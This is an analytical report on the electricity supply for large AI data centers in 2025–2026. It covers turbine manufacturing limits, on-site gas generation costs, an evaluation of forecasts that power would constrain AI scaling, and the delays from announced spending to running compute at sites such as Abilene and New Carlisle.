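The hottest blades in a large turbine are hard to make. They spin in gas that can be hotter than the melting point of their metal, so air has to flow through fine channels inside them to cool them. A foundry forms the channels by casting a nickel alloy around a ceramic core, and often cools the metal slowly so that the blade becomes a single crystal. A small flaw can ruin the blade. Few foundries can do this work, and jet engine makers need them too.

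A turbine factory therefore can't increase output just by adding an assembly line. GE Vernova says the castings and forgings for its 2028 output increase will arrive in 2027. Siemens Energy considered the same parts a major concern until early 2026. It has since made progress and is investing in making its own castings and ceramic cores in Florida, although most of those parts will go to turbines already in service.

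Overhauling turbines will take more factory capacity as more of them enter service. GE Vernova's largest model needs a major overhaul about every four years when it runs constantly. In July, 130 of these turbines were running and another 195 were under contract. The company expects to use some of its new capacity for their overhauls by the mid-2030s, which makes expansion less risky.

Turbine manufacturers are still cautious about expanding. A boom and bust around 2000 left them with too many factories, and Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) describes overcapacity as the industry's main story for most of the past decade. GE Vernova is adding about 400 new machines to its existing gas factories instead of building new factories, and is funding the expansion with customers' deposits. It began hiring and training workers about a year before raising output.

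Mitsubishi wants to double its capacity from the 2024 level but won't immediately take twice as many orders. Bruch said in August that he saw no reason to go beyond Siemens Energy's existing plan. That plan includes a larger expansion for medium-sized turbines, where annual capacity should double from about 50 units in fiscal 2025 to 100 in fiscal 2028.

The AI boom also adds uncertainty. Cash.ch's *Hoher Strombedarf* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy's shares fell in the autumn of 2026 on fears of stricter US AI regulation. In November the company said it would keep expanding, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Energietechnik* (2026).

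GE Vernova plans to raise output by half in about four years, or 11% a year. That is slow compared with the power of the largest AI data center, which has recently doubled every ten months. One company's expansion also has a limited effect on the whole market. Utility Dive quotes an estimate that if one manufacturer doubled its production, the industry's output could rise by 15 to 40%.

Smaller manufacturers may add supply sooner. Bruch expects more of them to enter the market for medium-sized turbines, and Ansaldo has returned to the United States after more than 30 years. Strazik said the supply of these turbines is hard to predict five or six years ahead.

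### Generator cost and cluster cost

A gigawatt of aircraft-derived turbines at the analyst's estimate of $1,800 per kilowatt costs

$1,800 × 1,000,000 kW = $1.8 billion.

At Epoch AI's rate, an AI data center that uses a gigawatt of facility power costs about $32 billion. The generators would add less than 6% to that cost, and only about 11% if their price doubled.

Waiting for power can cost more. About $22 billion of the $32 billion pays for servers and networking. If that equipment loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it without power for a year wastes more than $4 billion. A company can reduce the loss by ordering its chips later, but then it has no compute to use or rent out in the meantime.

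The same price increase is much harder to absorb for a company that sells electricity than for one that uses it to run AI chips. If a turbine's price rises by $1,800 per kilowatt, the owner has to recover 10% of that each year, and the plant runs for 8,000 hours a year, its electricity costs an extra 2.25 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is a large increase for factories and households. New Carlisle needs about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the increase would add about 3.4 cents to the cost of each H100-equivalent-hour, for which Anthropic pays up to $5.70 under its lease of the Colossus clusters.

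AI companies can therefore outbid most other turbine buyers, and there are signs that they have. Bruch said that a lot of turbine capacity had gone to data centers and the United States, and that many other customers had put off their decisions. GE Vernova's orders also cost over 20% more per kilowatt in the first half of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025, though part of the increase came from customers choosing more aeroderivatives and also buying steam equipment.

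An AI company can't always get a gas turbine sooner by bidding more, because GE Vernova has already promised most of its production slots to customers who paid deposits. A company that needs power quickly can look for a customer willing to give up a slot, or choose smaller generators.

### Pipelines, permits and spare units

Many good sites have no pipeline large enough for a gigawatt gas plant, and a new pipeline needs its own land and permits. GE Vernova won't turn a turbine slot reservation into a firm order until the customer has a clear schedule for both the pipeline and the construction contractor. Project Jupiter in New Mexico switched to fuel cells but still depends on a disputed pipeline.

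Turbines and engines also need air permits, and the legal fight over the Memphis turbines shows the risk of running them before getting permits. Pollution controls can reduce nitrogen oxide emissions, but a plant that burns more gas produces more nitrogen oxides to remove.

On-site power costs more than the generators needed to meet the load, because a site also needs spares. Suppose a site needs ten turbines at full load, and each one is available 95% of the time. If the site has only ten, all of them work at once for just 60% of the year (0.95¹⁰). With 12 turbines, the site has enough power 98% of the time and is short for about 170 hours a year. With 14, the shortage falls to about four hours.

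Adding four spare turbines for every ten raises the cost from $1.8 billion to about $2.5 billion per gigawatt, still only 8% of the data center's cost. But it increases demand for scarce turbines by 40%. A site needs fewer spares if it has a grid connection or can pause training when a turbine fails.

This calculation assumes that each turbine fails independently. A broken pipeline could stop all 14 at once, so Pacifico has designed another Texas project, Fort Spunky, with two separate gas supplies. Maintenance crews and parts can also become scarce when many sites run their turbines constantly. GE Vernova plans to greatly expand its repair capacity for aeroderivatives by the end of the decade.

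### On-site power already running

Far less generating capacity is running at AI sites than customers have ordered. Colossus 2 was running entirely on its turbines in May 2026, and Epoch AI's estimates for April and June imply that the site needed between about 590 and 1,140 megawatts at full load. In August, the southern gas plant at Meta's Prometheus campus was producing about 140 megawatts.

The combined capacity is roughly 0.7 to 1.3 gigawatts, or 3 to 6% of the 23 gigawatts that data centers have ordered or reserved from GE Vernova alone. The total for all AI sites is higher because it also includes the permitted turbines at Colossus 1 and plants at less closely watched sites.

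GW Ranch could become much larger than any of these, but nothing there was running by mid-2026. Pacifico plans to produce its first power in early 2027, install up to a gigawatt in 2028 and pass 5 gigawatts by 2031. Even on that schedule, most of the 7.65 gigawatts in its permit won't be available before 2029.

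## Predictions that electric power would limit AI scaling

Several forecasters expected AI to run short of electricity before it ran short of chips. By late 2026, waits for power had delayed many data centers, but power at the largest site was growing faster than before, and a shortage of chips was probably limiting the world's total compute more than power was. The forecasts may still come true later in the decade.

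### Claims with and without a date

The best-known claims come from executives. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters "if we could get the energy to do it", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling Congress that energy will limit the abundance of AI. None of these remarks includes a year or an amount of power, so nobody can test them.

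In May 2025, Elon Musk said that AI could run into power capacity problems by the middle of 2026, according to a CNBC headline that Epoch AI cites in its list of AI supercomputers.

Other forecasts were about how much power AI would need. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the largest AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if the power requirement kept doubling every year. Anthropic said the same year that AI in the United States would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. IFP, an American think tank, argued that staying at the frontier would probably require the ability to build 5-gigawatt clusters within five years.

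AI companies may use less power than forecast because they want less than expected, or because they can't get as much as they want. Power would have limited AI only in the second case.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated how much power AI would need and how much it could get. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would give about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

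To work out the power for such a run, Epoch started with Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on about 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by then. It also expected a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. So the power needed would rise by

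5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208 times,

to about 6 gigawatts.

Epoch estimated the supply by assuming that US data center capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If one company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into a single training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts.

Epoch made similar estimates for chips, training data and latency, which is the delay as chips wait for each other's results.

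| Limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

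The median estimate for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents, about five times what the trend required and enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The central estimate for power was only a third more than the trend required. Epoch therefore concluded that power would probably become the limit first, followed by chips, although the ranges overlapped so much that the order was far from certain.

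The estimate for linked sites depends on spreading one training run across the country. Each site can process its own part of a batch of data, and the sites need to combine their results only at the end of the batch. Epoch calculated that sending signals around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre would add about 110 milliseconds to each update. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates, so distance wasn't a serious obstacle.

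The amount of data to exchange was a bigger problem. With a single modern network switch at each site, combining the results for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, which would limit the training run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can install many switches and fibres in parallel, which costs little compared with the chips.

Epoch also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production. The United States added a net 250 gigawatts of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, and the energy industry has many more suppliers than advanced chipmaking. A company willing to pay for new plants could get much more power than forecast if it planned three to five years ahead. Epoch's main estimate assumes no unusual effort to build power plants.

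### The case that power is a smaller problem

Some researchers at the same institute later became more optimistic. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a December 2025 newsletter by Anson Ho and three colleagues explains why power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) argues that companies that can pay for AI chips can probably pay for power, even from expensive sources that they can build quickly, because energy costs little compared with the hardware. Ostrovsky also thinks the United States will probably generate enough power. Its output has been flat for decades, but this is poor evidence that the country can't build more, because demand has also been flat and inflation-adjusted electricity prices have barely changed since the early 2000s.

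The 2024 study had put the cost of power higher. It estimated that powering a $30,000 H100 with a new gas plant would cost up to $6,000, or 20% of the chip's price. It expected this share to reach about 40% by 2030, because the price of a given amount of compute was falling faster than its energy use. But $4,000 of the $6,000 was for building a plant with carbon capture, which nobody had deployed at scale. Building a plant without it would cost about $1,500 per chip. The turbines that AI companies now buy have no carbon capture, and add less than 6% to the cost of a data center.

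Data centers could also use spare capacity on the existing grid. Ostrovsky writes that if they cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times, this could make 76 gigawatts of spare capacity available. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* gives a range of 76–126 gigawatts for customers that can pause for a few hours at a time. Because the low end of that range matches Ostrovsky's figure, the two estimates probably come from the same research and shouldn't count as independent. Ostrovsky admits that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

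Works in Progress takes a middle position, arguing that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but can't connect them, or the plants to power them, to the grid fast enough. On this view, better connection rules would help more than promoting any particular kind of power plant.

The economic argument depends on how soon developers can get the equipment. The 2024 study assumed that they could build gas plants in under two years and get transformers within two. GE Vernova has since sold most of its turbines through 2030, and NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* says some transformers now take four or five years to arrive. A company seeking large turbines in 2026 would have to plan more than three to five years ahead, though it could get smaller ones sooner.

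Other sceptics doubt that electricity demand will grow as much as utilities expect. The Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites an analysis suggesting that load growth from data centers would be only about a third of what the grid operator PJM had forecast. The amount of power PJM tries to buy depends on its own forecast, so the shortfall in its July 2026 auction doesn't show whether these sceptics are right. Worldwide, though, AI's demand for power has grown very quickly so far.

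### The power record

In January 2019 the AI supercomputer that used the most power was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The table gives Epoch AI's power estimates for Summit and some later record holders. The first two rows come from an older dataset that may count power differently, and the rest list IT power.

| Date | Site | Power |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Summit | 13 MW |
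| Early 2025 | Colossus 1 | 280 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW |

In 2025 Epoch AI found that the power of leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every 13 months. The record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the rate is the same using only data from June 2025 onward. Growth at the largest sites therefore sped up in the years when power was predicted to limit it, partly through the use of gas turbines that ran without permits.

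Current plans suggest that the record for power at a single site will grow more slowly in 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site it tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of that year. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 4,300 megawatts by then. A site that large would probably have to be under construction already, although Epoch may have missed one or a company may expand an existing campus.

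Fairwater would still fit the older forecast of 9 gigawatts by 2030. If record facility power had doubled every year since Colossus 1 reached 280 megawatts, it would be about 2,700 megawatts in May 2028, which is roughly what Fairwater is projected to use. If Microsoft finishes on time, the recent growth looks more like a temporary rise above the longer trend than a permanently faster rate.

Developers limited to smaller sites could still do large training runs. According to Epoch's summary of an October 2025 report by its researchers Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. They expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

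### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Evidence by November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024: campuses of 1–5 GW by 2030 | New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are above 1 GW | Low end reached early, high end open |
| Epoch AI, 2024: about 30 GW for US AI by 2030 | Perhaps 13–18 GW was running at the end of 2025 | Probably much too low |
| Epoch AI, 2024: power limits training before chips do | Chips were probably the tighter limit in 2026 | Wrong so far, open for 2030 |
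| Musk, 2025: possible power problems by mid-2026 | His own site had no grid power but kept growing | Partly right |
| Epoch AI, 2025: largest machine needs 9 GW in 2030 | Ahead of that path, with 2028 plans close to it | Open |
| Anthropic, 2025: US AI needs 50 GW by 2028 | Demand is rising fast enough to make this plausible | Open |
| IFP: five-gigawatt clusters within five years | The largest tracked plan is about 2.7 GW of facility power | Open |

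The estimate of 13–18 gigawatts is rough. Epoch AI multiplies the power ratings of AI chips by 2.5 to allow for the rest of the data center, and gets about 30 gigawatts for all the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. About 75% of the computing power in Epoch's 2025 supercomputer dataset was in the United States, which would make the US share about 22 gigawatts. If 60 to 80% of the chips were already running, as the one- and two-quarter lags discussed earlier imply, the running chips in the US would account for 13–18 gigawatts.

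Epoch's 2024 study started from 3 gigawatts of AI capacity in North America at the end of 2023. Its forecast implied growth of about 47% a year, which gives 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025, or about 8 after adding cooling. Actual capacity was probably around twice that. Epoch had based the forecast on utilities' plans for ordinary data centers and called it conservative.

The study was also wrong, at least up to 2026, about which part of chip production would run short. Epoch expected packaging and memory to limit production, and thought wafers were unlikely to be the main constraint because data center GPUs used so few of them. Packaging capacity has since grown about as fast as TSMC planned or faster, while N3 wafers have run short. Epoch did say that AI chips might eventually dominate TSMC's most advanced production lines, but left this out of its main estimate.

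Power doesn't seem to explain the size of today's training runs. Suppose a company used all 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 for 100 days and got 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. The run would total about

1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

That equals the bottom of Epoch's range for a single campus in 2030. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredth as much. AI companies use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch finds that experiments and unreleased models use many times as much compute as the final training run. The largest final runs may use well over 10²⁶ FLOP, but a company could clearly make them larger with the power it already has.

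Musk's warning was reasonable as applied to the grid, since Colossus 2 still had no utility power in May 2026. But the site's estimated IT power nearly doubled between April and June, so the lack of a grid connection didn't stop it from growing.

The 2025 supercomputer list also included plans for particular sites. It projected that in 2026 Colossus 2 would reach about 1.4 million H100-equivalents and Abilene about 760,000. Both had passed those figures by November, although Musk's schedule implied that Colossus 2 would be finished by the middle of the year. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus was projected to have 1,500 megawatts in 2026 but fell well short. In early November, Epoch ranked it below Abilene, which had 824 megawatts of IT power. Microsoft had paused some planned construction in January 2025, according to the list, so the shortfall isn't clear evidence of a power shortage.

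### Whether chips or power were scarcer in 2026

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described data center power as one of the constraints of earlier years and wrote that hyperscalers would spend even more if they could get enough chips. But in June, Works in Progress called electricity the main bottleneck to the growth of AI, and eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026) suggested that "AI's next bottleneck may be electricity, not chips". CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also warns of a severe near-term shortage of electricity.

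These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different buyers and years. Chiam and colleagues were writing about hyperscalers' spending in 2026. Those companies had arranged most of that year's sites and power well in advance, so extra chips were harder to find than places to put them. eWeek's claim was about whether utilities would be able to deliver firm power to particular regions and substations. A developer waiting for a grid connection in Texas can't open its data center even if Nvidia delivers every chip it ordered.

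Location matters much more for power than for chips. A company can ship an accelerator to whichever data center is ready, but spare power in one state can't run a site in another unless power lines connect them. The two constraints also differ between countries. Anthropic says that China added over 400 gigawatts of power in one year, compared with several dozen in the United States. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and more electricity wouldn't make up for a lack of advanced chips there.

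Chiam and colleagues are probably right that chips limit total compute in 2026 and 2027 more than power does. Buyers agreed to pay much more for 2027 memory, which would make little sense if they had nowhere to install the finished accelerators. This evidence isn't decisive, because they were also paying more for turbines. Chips and power were both scarce, but a company short of grid power could often generate its own, while no company had a good substitute for N3 wafers.

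Power may become the tighter limit again around 2028. TSMC and the memory makers plan to open new factories in 2027 and 2028, as power gets scarcer in some important regions. Works in Progress reports that ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, forecasts too little power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. PJM's auction shortfall also begins that year. If the factories open on time and the shortages occur as forecast, many companies could have more chips than they can power.

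### Delayed sites and a cap on the total

A site can run only as much compute as its chips and its power both allow. If site i has chips that need cᵢ megawatts and a powered hall with room for pᵢ megawatts, the power in use across all sites is

Σ min(cᵢ, pᵢ).

Late power reduces the compute a company can use only when the company has no spare powered hall. For example, a company might have chips that need 300 megawatts and be building four halls of 100 megawatts each. If one hall's power is late, the company can install all its chips in the other three. If two are late, it can power only 200 megawatts of chips, and a third of them sit idle.

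In practice, moving chips between sites isn't that easy. A hall may lack the right cooling for a new rack, or another customer may have already leased it. But the example shows why counting delayed projects can't tell us how much compute has been lost. NYU DRI says that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation, and blames a shortage of power equipment. Like similar counts, this one may include many projects that were never realistic.

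Meta's tents in Ohio are a clearer case of a delay caused by power. Epoch later cut its estimate of the campus's May 2026 compute by 341,000 H100-equivalents, apparently to account for tents without power. That is less than 2% of the H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The loss could be smaller, because Meta may have used some of the chips meant for the campus elsewhere or delayed their delivery.

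Idle chips don't prove there is a power shortage, because an ordinary installation time of one quarter already leaves about a fifth of all chips not yet running. Epoch's estimate of 30 gigawatts is based on sales, so it counts every chip whether or not it has power.

In late 2026, Nvidia still had more chip orders than it could fill. If power were limiting the world's total AI compute, unused chips would pile up while every data center hall with power stayed full. Buyers would postpone their orders, and Nvidia would have to look for customers.

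## Measuring the lag from announced spending to compute online

At two of the best-documented gigawatt sites, the first building started running about 16 months after land clearing began, and the rest took another 9 to 13 months. Companies spend most of the money near the end, when they buy the servers, so the average dollar that a hyperscaler books as capex probably becomes running compute in five to ten months. Measuring from a public announcement is less useful, because companies may announce a project before or after starting work on it.

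### Choosing a start and a finish

The lag is easy to define:

lag = date the compute comes online − date a company commits the money

The measured lag depends on the choice of start and end dates. The start can be the date a company announces a project, signs a contract, breaks ground or records the spending. The end can be the date the site gets power, the first building begins running, the whole campus is running, or a laboratory finishes training a model there.

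Stargate shows how much this matters. When OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank announced the $500 billion data center programme in January 2025, its first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already under construction. The table compares Abilene with Amazon's New Carlisle site. The Abilene dates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and the New Carlisle dates are those given earlier. The last column counts eight buildings at Abilene and the 16 that Amazon first promised at New Carlisle.

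| Site | Clock starts | Months to first running building | Months to all promised buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Land clearing, May 2024 | 16 | 29 |
| Abilene | First buildings go up, September 2024 | 12 | 26 |
| Abilene | Stargate announcement, January 2025 | 8 | 21 |
| Abilene | First racks of chips arrive, June 2025 | 3 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon visits the land, May 2023 | 25 | 34 |
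| New Carlisle | Land clearing, February 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| New Carlisle | Public announcement, April 2024 | 14 | 23 |
| New Carlisle | Ground-breaking ceremony, September 2024 | 9 | 18 |

The lag at Abilene ranges from 3 to 29 months, depending on the dates chosen. Land clearing is probably the best starting point for comparing sites, because it is visible in satellite images and companies can't change its date for publicity.

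Ground-breaking ceremonies are a poor guide to when construction started. The ceremony at New Carlisle came seven months after land clearing. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reported the ground-breaking at Stargate's Michigan site in June 2026, but Epoch AI dates the start of construction there to the last quarter of 2025.

Contracts have clear dates but cover projects at very different stages. When Anthropic leased Colossus 1, the cluster was already running. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a lease in August 2026 for a campus that was still to be built. Nvidia's guarantees for that campus take effect as buildings become ready, starting in the fiscal year that begins in February 2028. The lag from contract to first building would therefore be about 18 to 29 months.

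The date when a site first trains a model is the hardest endpoint to establish, because laboratories rarely say which site they used. The best public evidence is for a type of machine rather than a site. Nvidia said that OpenAI had used GB200 systems to help train GPT-5.2 21 months after it announced the GB200.

### Abilene step by step

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
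|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Developer's announcement, satellite pictures |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Construction filing, satellite pictures |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Inferred from earlier buildings |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Inferred from earlier buildings |

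The two inferred dates are the weakest. Cleanview, citing a press release from the developer Crusoe, wrote that buildings 3 and 4 still weren't online in June 2026. Epoch's date for the last two buildings assumes that building 8's final stages take seven months, as building 3's did. Even the September figure depends on Epoch's guess that the six buildings Oracle said it had "delivered" to the customer had chips installed and ready to use.

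Abilene and New Carlisle both took 16 months from land clearing to first compute, but New Carlisle opened with seven buildings and 398 megawatts of IT power. Abilene opened with one building and took about 24 months to reach similar power.

Cleanview blames the delay on Stargate's reliance on its own power plants. It notes that the first gigawatt data center used grid power, and that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of power and cooling equipment problems. The outages are good evidence that the site was hard to run, but weaker evidence about why it opened slowly. Epoch reports that in March 2026 the on-site plant looked complete, while buildings 3 and 4 looked finished but weren't fully running, so fit-out or chip installation could equally have held them up.

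Cleanview has a stronger case on cost. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. Cleanview gives $9–11 billion as typical for an empty building with a power supply.

### Stargate's running capacity and its $500 billion

Stargate has seven US sites, with more than 9 gigawatts of planned facility power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Most of the sites should be complete at the end of 2028.

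Only the Abilene site seems to be running. The other two Texas sites had no IT power online in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. The New Mexico site, Project Jupiter, was still under construction in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In April, the Wisconsin and Michigan sites were at the foundation stage, and the Ohio site had only some cleared land.

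If all of Abilene is running, Stargate has 1.2 of its roughly 9 planned gigawatts, or about 13%. It has only about 5% of its planned compute, because Epoch expects the later sites to use more efficient chips and bring the total to 20 million H100-equivalents. Abilene's estimated cost of $31.2 billion is about 6% of the $500 billion announced. By November 2026, about 45% of the time between the announcement and the end of 2028 had passed.

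The percentage of money is misleading, though, because the seven sites may cost less than $500 billion. At Epoch's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, they would cost roughly $250–300 billion, and Abilene would be 10 to 12% of the total. The rest of the announced sum might pay for other sites or later generations of chips, or it might never be spent.

Most of the other sites started construction only in the second half of 2025 or later, so these low shares don't yet mean that Stargate is late. The site in Shackelford County, Texas, is a fairer test of how long new spending takes to produce compute, because its construction began after the announcement. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the site would have 310,000 H100-equivalents in January 2027. If that happens, the lag from the Stargate announcement to first compute at this second site will be about two years.

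The developer, Vantage, promised to deliver the first building in the second half of 2026, but that date looks tight. In April, the satellite data firm SynMax judged that December was the earliest possible delivery date, according to in.gr's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα data centers μπλοκάρουν την επέκταση της AI* (2026). Delivery here means handing the finished building to the tenant, who still has to get the computers running.

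### Hyperion and the forecasts for other sites

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has one of the longest schedules of the large sites. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, land clearing began in December 2024, new grid equipment should be in service in December 2026, and the first phase should start running in January 2028. Power should therefore arrive about 23 months after land clearing began, and compute should come online after 36 months.

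Epoch gave the same January 2028 date in November 2025, but its estimate of the compute has changed. It first estimated 5 million H100-equivalents for the completed campus. In June 2026 it estimated 3.7 million for January 2028, and in September it raised that figure to 4.1 million.

The date's stability is limited evidence of its accuracy, because the date comes from a Meta blog post rather than from progress on the site. The date could also be too late. Two buildings had roofs by April 2026, and Epoch's usual 150-day allowance for fit-out would make them ready that September. Even if they had to wait until December for grid power, they could open a year ahead of the forecast. Epoch's timeline gives a single date for the whole first phase, but Meta will probably open the buildings one by one.

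Enough time has passed to check Epoch AI's forecasts for other sites. In November 2025, it listed five data centers that would probably pass a gigawatt of facility power in 2026. The last column uses Epoch's later power estimates and multipliers.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | By March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April and June 2026 |
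| Microsoft, Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026, borderline | Probably just short in November 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 2028 (projected) |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

Four of the five had reached or very nearly reached a gigawatt by November 2026. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene were up to about four months late. Developers' plans for Abilene slipped by a similar amount. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* gave mid-2026 as the target for the last six buildings.

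Some of the movement comes from better information rather than slower building. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch removed five buildings and a tent from its Prometheus estimate after an industry expert explained they didn't hold the AI chips Epoch had assumed. Later that month, a post by Oracle showed that Abilene had half the running capacity Epoch had just reported.

Forecasts of size have also sometimes been too low. Early in 2025, Data Center Dynamics, citing Bloomberg, reported that Abilene would have 64,000 GB200s by the end of 2026. If each one is a single GPU, that is about 163,000 H100-equivalents. The six buildings that Oracle confirmed in September have almost five times as much compute. Colossus 2 was also slightly larger than forecast. Dates at the largest sites have mostly slipped, but their compute has sometimes exceeded the plan.

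### From booked capex to running compute

We can't infer the lag for the whole industry from individual sites, because the best-documented ones are unusually large and well funded. Another approach is to compare companies' spending with the compute that comes online.

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capex, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. At that rate, each month of lag leaves about $77 billion of spending not yet producing compute.

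The lag is very different for the two main kinds of spending. A company pays for land, concrete and switchgear throughout construction, so the average construction dollar waits about half the building period. Servers arrive when the hall is nearly ready, and Epoch AI assumes they start work a quarter after sale. In Epoch's cost model, servers and networking make up 68% of the total and construction 32%. If construction takes 16 to 24 months and the spending is fairly even, the average construction dollar waits about 10 months. The overall average is then

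0.68 × 3 months + 0.32 × 10 months ≈ 5 months.

In a slower case, servers would take six months to start work and construction would take three years, as at Hyperion. The average lag on construction spending would then be 18 months, and the overall average would rise to about 10 months. Sites that build their own power plants fall between these cases. With Crusoe's construction costs and Epoch's server costs, construction is over 40% of the total and the average lag is about 6 months.

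These are estimates for a typical AI data center, and company accounts can't confirm them precisely. Companies record unfinished buildings and equipment as construction in progress. If spending were steady, dividing that amount by the value of assets finished each year would give the average construction time. When spending grows rapidly, the result is too high. Suppose every project takes exactly one year, and a company spends $100 billion in the first year and $200 billion in the second. At the end of the second year, it has $200 billion in progress and has finished $100 billion of assets that year. Dividing the two gives a construction time of two years, twice the true figure.

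Leases cause another problem. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, but Crusoe built the halls, so Oracle's capex leaves out much of the slow part of the project.

Comparing capex directly with compute is also too imprecise to measure the lag. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so chipmakers sold about 13 million that year. If the five hyperscalers got 71% of them, the same as their share of the stock, those chips and their data centers would cost about $290 billion at Abilene's cost per H100-equivalent and about $475 billion at New Carlisle's. The five companies' capex that year was roughly $400 billion, or 1.33% of US GDP, and it also paid for warehouses and ordinary servers. The two cost estimates differ by about $185 billion, which is more than the companies could plausibly have spent on unfinished work.

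Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the quarter to October 2026, about 25% of the five companies' third-quarter capex. The rest of their capex went to buildings, power equipment, their own chips and other items.

Purchase commitments come much earlier than capex. Of the $390 billion that Nvidia had promised suppliers as of October 2026, most falls due by January 2028. If payments are spread evenly within each fiscal year, the average dollar falls due about 12 months after that October date. A memory stack then takes roughly five months to become part of a running machine, and a logic wafer takes almost seven. The average lag from Nvidia's commitments to compute is therefore at least 17 to 19 months, and longer if measured from the day Nvidia signed. A hyperscaler's capex on the same servers comes at the end of that period.

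Comparing chip sales with data center power use could in principle show how many accelerators are waiting to be installed. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites a Stanford report that AI data centers were using 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025. But that figure matches Epoch AI's estimate, which is based on chip sales, so it probably includes chips that haven't been installed yet.

A count of running sites would be a better measure, but it isn't yet accurate enough to distinguish a lag of one quarter from a lag of two. As before, a one-quarter lag would mean that about 80% of all chips are running, and a two-quarter lag about 60%. In September 2026 Epoch AI covered about 44% of the world's AI compute, and even its power estimates for known sites can easily be wrong by a fifth.

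### Growth in the world's AI compute

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

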